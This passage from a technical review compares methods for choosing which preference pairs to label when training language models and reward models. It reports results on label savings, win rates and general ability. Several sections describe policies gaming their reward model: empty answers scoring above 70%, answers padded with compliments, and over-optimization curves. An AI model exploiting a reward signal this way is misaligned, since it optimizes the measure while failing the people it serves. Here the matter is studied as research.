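To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to each test prompt and used the learned reward model to pick one. The judge then compared that answer with an ordinary one. Averaged over five seeds, double Thompson sampling matched the win rate that random sampling reached with 30,000 queries, using about a tenth as many.

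Part of this saving probably comes from the test, which requires the reward model to identify the best of 100 answers. Double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on the leading candidates, while a random pair includes any particular answer only 2% of the time. Active selection also required more text, since about 3,000 active queries take 300,000 generated answers and 30,000 random ones take 60,000.

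Ensemble disagreement did very well early but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the disagreement method kept refining its estimates of answers that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. This resembles the failure in Li and Yan's three-answer example.

Keeping the language model fixed simplifies the experiment, but leaves open whether active selection would still need fewer choices if the model changed during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates both the language model and the reward model, and reports that fewer than 20,000 choices matched the results of offline training with 200,000.

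### Optimal design with large reward models as judges

Shen and colleagues also measured only the reward model. Their active reward modeling study used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had ten answers per prompt. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate pairs from their answers, and chose between 125 and 1,000 of them for an open reward model to label.

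Their preferred rule is D-optimal design, applied to the features that the last layer of the reward model uses. The program looks for the batch of pairs whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, so a pair adds little if its outcome is predictable or its two answers have similar features. A second version also includes the information from earlier batches.

Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so the program estimates how much each pair affects the determinant and selects the pairs with the largest effect. Retraining the small reward model on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes.

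Shen and colleagues compared eight methods over five random seeds. They describe seven active rules, so the eighth is presumably random sampling. The two D-optimal rules ranked 500 new answers per prompt more accurately than the other methods, and the judge gave higher rewards to the answers they picked as best. The other methods varied much more between runs. Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules further. The study shows the margins only in charts and doesn't state how many fewer labels the D-optimal rules needed.

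These results agree with Melo and colleagues' finding that selecting by information gain beat random sampling on Reddit summaries only when combined with a diversity term. D-optimal design includes diversity in its score.

### Selecting pairs to train the policy

Muldrew and colleagues used the labels to train the language model itself with DPO, which takes the reward of an answer from the language model's own probabilities:

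implied reward of an answer = c · ln(probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

Here c is a constant. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely.

Their main rule picks the pairs with the largest gap between the two implied rewards, where the model's prediction is most confident. This is the reverse of uncertainty sampling. The argument for it is that DPO learns most from confident mistakes. With a gap of 3, the pair gets a weight of 0.95 in the next update if the judge contradicts the model, but only 0.05 if the judge agrees. A pair with no gap gets 0.5 either way. The rule therefore depends on the model often being confidently wrong.

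In each round, the current model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 movie-review openings or 2,048 Reddit posts, and the rule selected 128 pairs for GPT-4 to label. A combined rule first ranked a larger set of prompts by entropy, here the language model's uncertainty about what to write, and then applied the largest-gap rule to the top-ranked prompts. The language models were small, with 774 million parameters for reviews and 805 million for summaries. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the original model's text for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit posts.

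| Task and labels | Random sampling | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Muldrew and colleagues report an average gain of 1 to 6% from the largest-gap rule. The methods were level after the first 128 labels, as expected, because the current and original models are identical at that point. Every implied reward is therefore zero, and there are no gaps to rank.

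The win rates also give a rough estimate of how many labels active selection saves. On reviews, the largest-gap rule reached an 82% win rate with 256 labels. Interpolating between the measured points, random sampling would need about 450 labels to match it, a saving of around 43%. At an 87% win rate, the saving drops to about 27%. Selecting by entropy alone did little better than random sampling.

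Later tests of the largest-gap rule went less well. *ActiveDPO* compared it with random sampling on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B, using Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. The rule worked well on Gemma but did worse than random sampling on Llama-2. The researchers think this is because the implied reward becomes more accurate during training, so most pairs with a large gap are ones the model already ranks correctly and learns little from.

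*ActiveDPO* proposes choosing answer pairs based on how each label would change the language model. For each answer in a pair, the program computes the gradient of the implied reward, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that reward. It picks pairs whose two gradients differ most in directions that earlier labels have not covered. To keep the computation manageable, the program uses a small set of trainable parameters and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same magnitude, because answer length would otherwise influence the choice.

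Each round started with 1,000 random prompts and three new answers to each, which gave 3,000 pairs. Every method, including random sampling, chose 50 pairs per round for labeling from a pool built this way and used the same training procedure. The judges were open reward models trained on human preferences. *ActiveDPO* reports consistently higher average rewards than random sampling but shows the margins only in charts. In one comparison the methods ended with about the same reward, and the researchers note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and very noisy data.

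A separate experiment in the same study suggests that reusing labels can be a problem, because examples that suit one model may not suit another, even when both started from the same pretrained network. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained each version separately on three preference data sets. One data set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Lowell and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests on classification.

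Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, updated the policy continuously and used Thompson sampling to choose answers. On models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, their method needed fewer AI-judge queries than ordinary online sampling or their own rerun of the largest-gap rule.

### A broader test of entropy and reward gaps

Oh and colleagues tested a version of the combined rule, which picks prompts by entropy and then pairs by reward gap, on newer language models. The policies were Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The judges ranged from a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to three versions of GPT-5, and included a strong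 open reward model from the Skywork family and Beaver, a reward model trained for safety.

Both arms generated answers with the current policy and had the same budgets for labels and training. Oh and colleagues ran three seeds per setting and used the same judge that had supplied the labels to measure the policy's win rate against its starting point. Unlike the studies above, they also tracked general ability, measured as the average change in accuracy on seven standard tests, including ones on science and common-sense reasoning.

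Active selection showed no consistent advantage over random sampling. Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The GPT-5 judges were the strongest.

| Task and judge | Policy | Random sampling | Active selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
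| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

A win rate of 49% means the trained policy was no better than its starting point. In the three harmlessness rows, general ability rose slightly with both methods. It rose 0.2 to 1.1 points more with active selection, so neither method was better on both measures.

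The ten combinations in which active selection led are weaker evidence than they look. In six of them, the random runs had lost more than nine points of general ability on average. In the other four, the lead was two points or less, which is within or close to the variation between seeds.

### Runs that lost general ability

Oh and colleagues found that active selection helped only by reducing losses in general ability. When they trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, general ability fell by 9.6 points on average with random sampling and did not fall with active selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random sampling and 0.4 points with active selection.

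The random runs with Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points. With three seeds, that is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing, so the comparison may rest on a single failed run. Large losses also occurred with active selection in other settings. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random sampling. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six with random sampling and in three with active selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce variation in fragile settings, but with the stronger judges, almost no large losses occurred on harmlessness with either method.

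The failed runs show how misleading a win rate can be, since a study that reported only the judge's scores would count the following two as progress. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, answers averaged about 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A Llama-3.2-3B policy trained with DeBERTa answered a question about the chemical naphthalene with a remark about an election.

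### What the extra computing costs

One cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection as with random sampling (181 seconds versus 9 seconds). Active selection took longer because it generates extra answers and computes their entropy and implied rewards.

Whether the extra GPU time matters depends on the price of a label. If a cycle covers the training batch of 64 pairs, the extra time is under 3 seconds per label. A person spends a minute or more on each comparison, so a method that saved a third of human labels would easily justify the added computing. It is harder to justify when an AI judge's labels cost a cent or two each, and here it produced no reliable gain in win rate.

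Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one active method, and that their prompts came from only two sources and left out areas such as coding and long reasoning. They also note that they tested no policy above 7 billion parameters and that very large models might behave differently.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Answers per prompt | Source of answers | Parameters | Judge for labels and scores | Result against random sampling |
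| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 | Fixed model | Not given | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | About a tenth of the queries |
| Shen and colleagues | 10 | Fixed set | 2–8 billion | Open reward models | More accurate reward model |
| Muldrew and colleagues | 2 | Current policy | About 0.8 billion | GPT-4 | Win rate up 1–6% |
| *ActiveDPO* | 3 | Current policy | 2–7 billion | Open reward models | Higher average reward |
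| Oh and colleagues | Not given | Current policy | 1.7–7 billion | DeBERTa to GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

The number of candidate answers per prompt limits what a selection rule can choose. With 100 answers, there are 4,950 pairs per prompt, so the rule can look for two strong answers. When a prompt has only two answers, they form a single pair, and the rule can choose only which prompts to label. The largest saving comes from the study with the most candidates, though that study also kept its language model fixed.

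Oh and colleagues argue that modern pretrained models need little steering, and that random pairs of fresh answers from the current policy are informative enough to be good training data. Their study doesn't test either explanation directly, because it never trains on older answers or varies the strength of the starting model on its own. Model strength can't be the whole explanation, since Shen and colleagues found gains with models of up to 8 billion parameters. But they measured those gains in a reward model, which has to learn the judge's preferences from the labels and may benefit more from well-chosen ones.

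Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the selection rule. The null result is for a rule based on large reward gaps, and *ActiveDPO* had already found that such a rule could do worse than random sampling on a 7-billion-parameter model. The test did not include D-optimal design, gradient-based selection or double Thompson sampling, so it does not contradict their results. However, nobody has shown that those results would hold with the GPT-5 judges and the checks on general ability.

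Those checks matter most for *ActiveDPO*. Its judge for long answers is the DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. On harmlessness prompts, policies trained with that judge reached win rates above 90%, but some lost general ability. On helpfulness prompts, which are closer to the questions in *ActiveDPO*, general ability did not fall, but random sampling had the higher win rate with all three policies. *ActiveDPO* reports only rewards and win rates, so its gains could come from better answers or from policies learning the judge's quirks faster.

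## Experiments that separate fresh responses from selected queries

Many studies of active selection collect labels on the policy's latest responses as it trains and also choose which of those responses to label. If the trained policy beats one that learned from a fixed data set, either the fresh responses or the selection could be the reason. Fresh responses can help without any selection because they contain the policy's current mistakes, which may be rare in an older data set.

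A comparison isolates selection only if both arms draw on the same kind of responses. Oh and colleagues met this condition and found random pairs of current responses hard to beat. Dwaracherla and colleagues also met it, because they never changed the language model, so their tenfold saving in labels came from query selection alone. The headline result of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the 2026 Google DeepMind study in which fewer than 20,000 labels matched 200,000, does not meet it, because it compares a method that selects queries from fresh responses with one that uses neither selection nor fresh responses. The DeepMind team also trained two intermediate arms, which help separate the gain from selection from the gain from fresh responses.

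### Fresh responses without selection

By 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were retraining chatbots about once a week and having crowdworkers compare answers from the newest versions. Crowdworkers preferred these chatbots to ones trained on a static data set, even though no acquisition function picked the comparisons.

In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online training, which collects judgements on answers the policy has just written, with offline training, which uses pairs that exist before training starts. Online training had a clear advantage. They tested whether the offline data covered too few kinds of answer or was of poor quality, but neither explanation accounted for the gap by itself. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but those policies wrote worse answers.

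Selecting queries well from a fixed pool of old responses can improve the estimate of what people like, but it can't correct the policy on text that only the current policy would write. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem in robots, where collecting all the labels at the start led to poor policies.

### Four arms and one simulated judge

The DeepMind team built every arm on a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. According to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the study used about 200,000 training prompts and measured each policy by its win rate against the starting model. A simulator based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data generated the choices.

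| Arm | Source of the responses | Rule for picking the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Starting model | Random |
| Periodic | Policy, updated every 400 batches | Random |
| Online | Policy, updated every batch | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Exploration | Policy, updated every batch | Pair with the greatest ensemble variance from 16 responses |

The periodic arm updates its policy every 25,600 choices (400 batches of 64). Before the first update, it has labels only on the starting model's responses, just like the offline arm. Its curve therefore can't show any benefit from fresh responses at 20,000 labels, the point used for the exploration arm's headline result.

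The online arm repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The program picks one pair per prompt, and the simulator chooses between the two responses.
3. The program updates the reward model on those 64 choices.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, and the reward model ranks them.
5. The program updates the policy using the highest-ranked response paired with the lowest, and the second-highest paired with the second-lowest.

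The policy update adds a small positive constant, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, to every training signal. The team found that without this constant, performance tended to collapse partway through training. So the gain from fresh responses in this study also depends on a training method that can use them without such a collapse.

In step 2, the exploration arm instead scores all 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses by ensemble disagreement and sends the highest-scoring pair to the simulator. The ensemble's 100 members share the same large language model and reward estimate, and each adds the outputs of its own two small networks to that estimate. One network keeps its random starting weights, and the other trains on the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the trained network can learn to offset the random one. Without enough labels, the random outputs remain and the members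 disagree.

This design may avoid the overly similar ensemble members that Gleave and Irving suspected in their test, because its fixed random networks keep the members different even though they share almost everything else. Together, the additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

One prompt used to illustrate the rule asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which give the simulator no real difference to judge. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". Suppose 14 of the 16 responses mean "positive" and two mean "neutral". Only 28 of the 120 pairs then contain both answers, so a random pair would be useful about 23% of the time. The benefit of the rule should be smaller for long, open-ended answers, where any two responses are likely to differ meaningfully.

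### Dividing the tenfold gain

Let N be the number of labels an arm needs to reach a given win rate. The total gain is then a product:

N(offline) / N(exploration) = [N(offline) / N(online)] × [N(online) / N(exploration)]

The first ratio on the right is the gain from fresh responses, and the second is the gain from selecting among them. In the table below, the headline gain is set to exactly tenfold, with 200,000 labels for the offline arm and 20,000 for the exploration arm. The figures for the online arm are invented.

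| Labels the online arm needs | Gain from fresh responses | Gain from selection | Labels saved by selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160,000 | 1.25 times | 8 times | 87.5% |
| 100,000 | 2 times | 5 times | 80% |
| 50,000 | 4 times | 2.5 times | 60% |
| 25,000 | 8 times | 1.25 times | 20% |

Every row is consistent with the headline result, but the measured win rates rule out the extremes in which fresh responses or selection alone accounts for the whole gain. According to The Weekly Salt's summary, periodic and plain online training both help, but neither matches the exploration arm. Selection therefore adds something to fresh responses, but less than the full factor of ten. The DeepMind team's discussion gives a ratio only for the exploration arm against the offline one, so estimating selection's share requires comparing the plotted curves.

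That reading is sensitive to small errors in win rate because these ratios compare label counts at equal performance. Suppose an arm's loss rate, the share of comparisons its policy loses, falls by a fifth each time the number of labels grows tenfold. At a loss rate of 30%, ten times the labels would then raise the win rate by only six points. If the online curve were two points too low by chance, the division between fresh responses and selection would shift by a factor of more than two.

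The exploration arm also has a different reward head, the final part of the network, which turns the language model's internal representation into a score. The other arms use a single linear layer, while the exploration arm uses a small network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, alongside the ensemble. A more flexible head might learn more from the same labels, in which case some of the gain credited to selection comes from the head. It might also overfit when labels are few, and the curves would then understate the benefit of selection. Running the exploration arm's reward model with random pairs would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

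The policy trains on the common reward estimate, and the ensemble only chooses queries, so apart from the new head, selection can affect the policy only by changing which pairs get labels.

None of the four arms selects queries from the starting model's responses, so the study measures what selection adds when responses are already fresh, which might differ from what it adds to an old data set. Selection could help more with fresh responses if a trained policy gives much the same answer every time, because random pairs would then often be near-copies. It could help less if the policy's own recent mistakes are so informative that random pairs work as well as selected ones. Oh and colleagues favour the second explanation for their null result.

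The online arms would be harder to run with real annotators, because the policy changes after every 64 choices and people can't answer instantly as the simulator does. If 64 people each took five minutes per choice, training would wait about 26 hours for 20,000 labels. That delay is manageable, but all 64 people would have to be available for every batch. A developer with fewer annotators, or one who hires them through a contractor, would probably end up with something closer to the periodic arm.

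### The thousandfold projection

The DeepMind team also projects that its method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. It fitted each arm's win rate w with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the fitted win rate would be 50%, and b controls how quickly the loss rate falls. Setting two such curves equal shows that the gain in label efficiency grows as n^(k−1), where k is the exploration arm's b divided by the offline arm's. To get from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, k must be about 2.2.

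A small error in k changes the projection a lot. With k = 2 the gain at 1 million labels would be 500, and with k = 1.8 it would be about 230. The projection also assumes the offline curve holds far beyond the data, from roughly 200,000 labels to a billion. The formula assumes both arms approach a win rate of 100%. If the offline arm levelled off lower, no number of offline labels would match the exploration arm once it passed that level, and the ratio would have no finite value.

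The Weekly Salt likewise considers the gain measured in the simulator the most solid part of the paper. It finds the scaling claim much weaker because the thousandfold figure is extrapolated and the whole study relies on one simulator. Real annotators, other mixes of prompts or stronger starting models might give different curves.

### A later comparison with online training

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-arm experiment with another judge or with people. The closest later study, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), compares several methods that all work on fresh responses. Its own method also selects prompts, which the DeepMind team left to future work.

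For each prompt, the current policy writes 20 answers, and each member of an ensemble of reward models votes for the answer it scores highest. If p_j is the share of votes for answer j, the prompt's score is the vote entropy:

VE = −Σ p_j·log p_j

The score is zero when all the ensemble members pick the same answer. The program then splits each batch of prompts into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, at the threshold that maximizes the product of the two groups' sizes and the squared difference between their average scores. A judge labels pairs only from the high-scoring prompts. For each low-scoring prompt, the ensemble labels the pair on which its average prediction is most confident.

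For a prompt that goes to the judge, the program picks one answer by Thompson sampling. The other is the answer whose reward difference from the first varies most across the ensemble. Before choosing, the program applies a filter meant to remove near-ties, discarding any pair for which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss.

Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. The passive baseline, online DPO, sampled both answers from the current policy. AERO reached higher win rates than this baseline with the same number of judge labels, up to 30,000 for the larger model. It also beat the Thompson-sampling method of Liu, Chen and colleagues, but by a smaller margin.

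AERO and online DPO both use current responses, so freshness can't explain AERO's lead. But AERO's policy trains on the ensemble's labels as well as the judge's. If half the prompts in each batch went to the ensemble, AERO could train on nearly 30,000 more pairs than online DPO for the same 30,000 judge labels. AERO's lead therefore combines better-chosen queries with more training data. A closer test of the selection rule would send the same number of randomly chosen prompts to the judge and let the ensemble label the rest.

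The reward model that supplied the labels also produced the win rates. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark with a separate judge, Singhal and colleagues describe AERO's results only as competitive. They also tried an 8-billion-parameter model, but with a single seed.

### Which fresh responses to compare

In theory, comparing a fresh response with a stale one can waste labels. Li and Yan construct a case with three possible answers, one bad and two good, with one of the good answers better than the other. The original language model nearly always gives the bad answer. Some exploration methods compare an answer from the current policy with one from this original model, so almost every query compares a good answer with the bad one, and few compare the two good answers.

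Suppose three answers have rewards 0, 8 and 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worst answer beats the best about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the result is almost always known in advance. Comparing the two good answers gives over 2,000 times as much information, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer beats the other. The policy needs this comparison to choose between them, but rarely gets it. If the original model gives each good answer once in a thousand responses, Li and Yan's proof does not rule out the policy remaining suboptimal for about a thousand rounds.

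The proof guarantees only that this has a probability of at least 1/64 and that the shortfall is at least 0.01. It shows that a fixed opponent can hold back learning, but not that this is common. In Li and Yan's own method, the opponent is the previous policy, which improves along with the current one.

### Uncertain queries that don't help the robot

In robotics, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor label efficiency of existing methods to query-policy misalignment. Queries that improve the reward model overall may not help the robot learn.

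An invented example shows how this can happen. A walking robot has stored 1,000 pairs of clips, 900 showing early stumbling and 100 showing its current gait. The reward model predicts 70% of the stumbling comparisons correctly and 60% of the walking ones. The predictions of its ensemble members differ more on the stumbling pairs, so a rule that selects queries by disagreement chooses those pairs for labeling next.

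| | Stumbling pairs | Walking pairs | All stored pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new labels | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| After labelling stumbling pairs | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| After labelling walking pairs | 70% | 80% | 71% |

Labels on stumbling give by far the more accurate reward model, but the robot no longer stumbles. To improve further, it needs a reward model that can distinguish a good gait from a slightly better one, and labels on stumbling don't teach that distinction.

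Hu and colleagues favour queries close to the current policy over queries that are merely uncertain. They also mix recent and older experience when training the policy, so that it learns more from behaviour on which the reward model has recent labels. They report substantial reductions in both labels and robot training time.

This rule works more like random sampling from a fresher candidate pool than like active selection in the usual sense, because it doesn't estimate how much the reward model would learn from an answer. A gain from it is therefore evidence for fresh queries. Such a gain also suggests that some random baselines in robotics are weaker than they need to be. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues drew every method's candidates from all the stored clips, including behaviour the robot had abandoned. Random pairs of recent clips might have done better.

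Uncertainty can still be useful if the rule applies it to the right behaviour. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a robot that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The paper splits the gap between the learned policy and the best one into two terms. One depends on the recorded data, and no choice of labels can reduce it. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the states the best policy would visit.

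A selection rule should therefore reduce uncertainty about those states, but the program doesn't know the best policy in advance. The paper's method, SURE, instead uses states from which the robot can reach places that currently look valuable, and combines this criterion with the reward model's uncertainty. In experiments in several domains, SURE reached strong performance with fewer labels than competing selection strategies. Since the recorded data stay the same whatever the rule picks, fresh behaviour can't account for the difference. However, the labels are numerical rewards, and answers to preference queries are noisier and each carry less information.

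DUO, a method by Xuening Feng and colleagues for preference queries about robots, pursues both aims. It favours clips that resemble the current policy's behaviour, ranks them by epistemic uncertainty, and uses clustering to avoid near-duplicates. On walking and robot-arm tasks, it substantially outperformed earlier methods with the same number of queries. However, DUO differs from those methods in the freshness of the clips, the uncertainty score and the diversity of the queries, all at once. Measuring how much the uncertainty score adds would require a comparison with random pairs of equally recent clips.

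## Studies that measure both the reward model and the trained policy

Most of the studies so far scored either the reward model or the policy. A few scored both, and a selection method that does well on one measure can do worse than random sampling on the other.

### Errors that accuracy hides

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs it orders correctly, with every pair counted equally. A policy in training is scored only on answers it generates, and it shifts towards the ones the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model orders 95% of pairs correctly but gives its highest scores to any answer that ends with a compliment. Few test answers end that way, so the flaw barely lowers its accuracy, but a policy trained on it will soon end every answer with a compliment. A reward model that orders only 85% of pairs correctly may produce a better policy if all its errors are on near-ties.

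Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human annotators. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised a policy against that second model, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rises at first and then falls. For reinforcement learning, it follows the curve

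R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 1/3 to 1/4 moves the peak from about 7.4 to 20 and doubles its height. In runs with 90,000 labels, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, and only β changed.

A similar law for the number of labels would show how much the policy benefits from a label saving on the reward model. Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but identified no explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Overoptimization also occurs when policies are trained without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits the win rates of policies trained with methods such as DPO, with half the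 error of a quadratic curve.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time reinforcement learning needs to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the reward model's rewards for the starting policy's answers. If v falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold, even if the reward model orders every pair correctly.

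They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as the source of the true reward. One of their reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave them rewards that were close together, and it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. They also varied which answers the reward models learned from, and the table gives the accuracy of the two extremes.

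| Answers used for training | Accuracy on recorded answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded only | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The policy's own only | 63.0% | 66.0% |

Reward models that did well on recorded answers but badly on the policy's own answers trained poor policies. A test that replays recorded preferences would rank such a reward model above one that trains a better policy.

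Razin and colleagues note that accuracy still helps, since more accurate reward models usually hold up better against over-optimization later in training. When the reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always optimal.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of this distinction. It is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

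In the first experiment, 113 reward models each chose one of 16 answers that an 8-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 3, had written to a range of test questions. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. The second experiment used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 itself with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Reward models built from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they topped the benchmark.

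Other studies also find a weak link between reward model accuracy and policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports only a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, and equally accurate reward models produced quite different policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the policy's improvement, while accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted it much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap" and reports that its own benchmark tracks policy quality more closely than others do.

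An active method can therefore raise accuracy by several points and leave a PPO-trained policy no better.

### Thirty models, one label per prompt

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of choosing answer pairs and scored each on both measures. For every prompt, the program works as follows:

1. Thirty open language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write an answer.
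2. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model estimates each answer's reward and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. An AI judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scores each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

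The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The team trained Tulu 3 on the resulting pairs with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2. They separately trained a reward model on the pairs and scored it on RewardBench 2. The DPO training didn't use that reward model, so the study compares two uses of preference labels and can't show what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's errors.

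Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the strongest answers.

The paper introduces two other methods, which favour pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DRTS (double reverse Thompson sampling) draws a plausible reward for each answer and takes the answer with the highest, then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer would most clearly beat the other if the reward estimates for both erred in the first one's favour.

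The remaining methods use no reward estimates. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback heuristic scores four random answers and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and assumes the larger model's answer is better.

The table lists the judge's average scores for the two answers in each pair and the gains over the untrained starting model, which averaged 0.506 on the four policy tests and scored 0.290 on the reward benchmark.

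| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gain, trained policy | Gain, reward benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback heuristic | 4.7 | 3.8 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
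| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 on the policy tests and 0.02 on the reward benchmark as real. By that standard, InfoMax matched random sampling on the reward benchmark but produced a clearly worse policy. DeltaQwen had the best policy and by far the worst reward model. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between reward-benchmark and policy scores is about 0.18, but it is 0.68 without DeltaQwen.

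Active selection also saved more labels for the policy than for the reward model. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least 83%. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full data set without active selection, a saving of about a third.

The lead on the trained policy is more reliable than the lead on the reward benchmark. Over five seeds, DRTS averaged +0.114 on the policy tests and DeltaUCB averaged +0.101, both well above random sampling's +0.046. On the reward benchmark they averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random sampling's +0.278. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning. The team chose the ensemble's settings separately for each measure, so an active method's two figures probably come from different sets of pairs.

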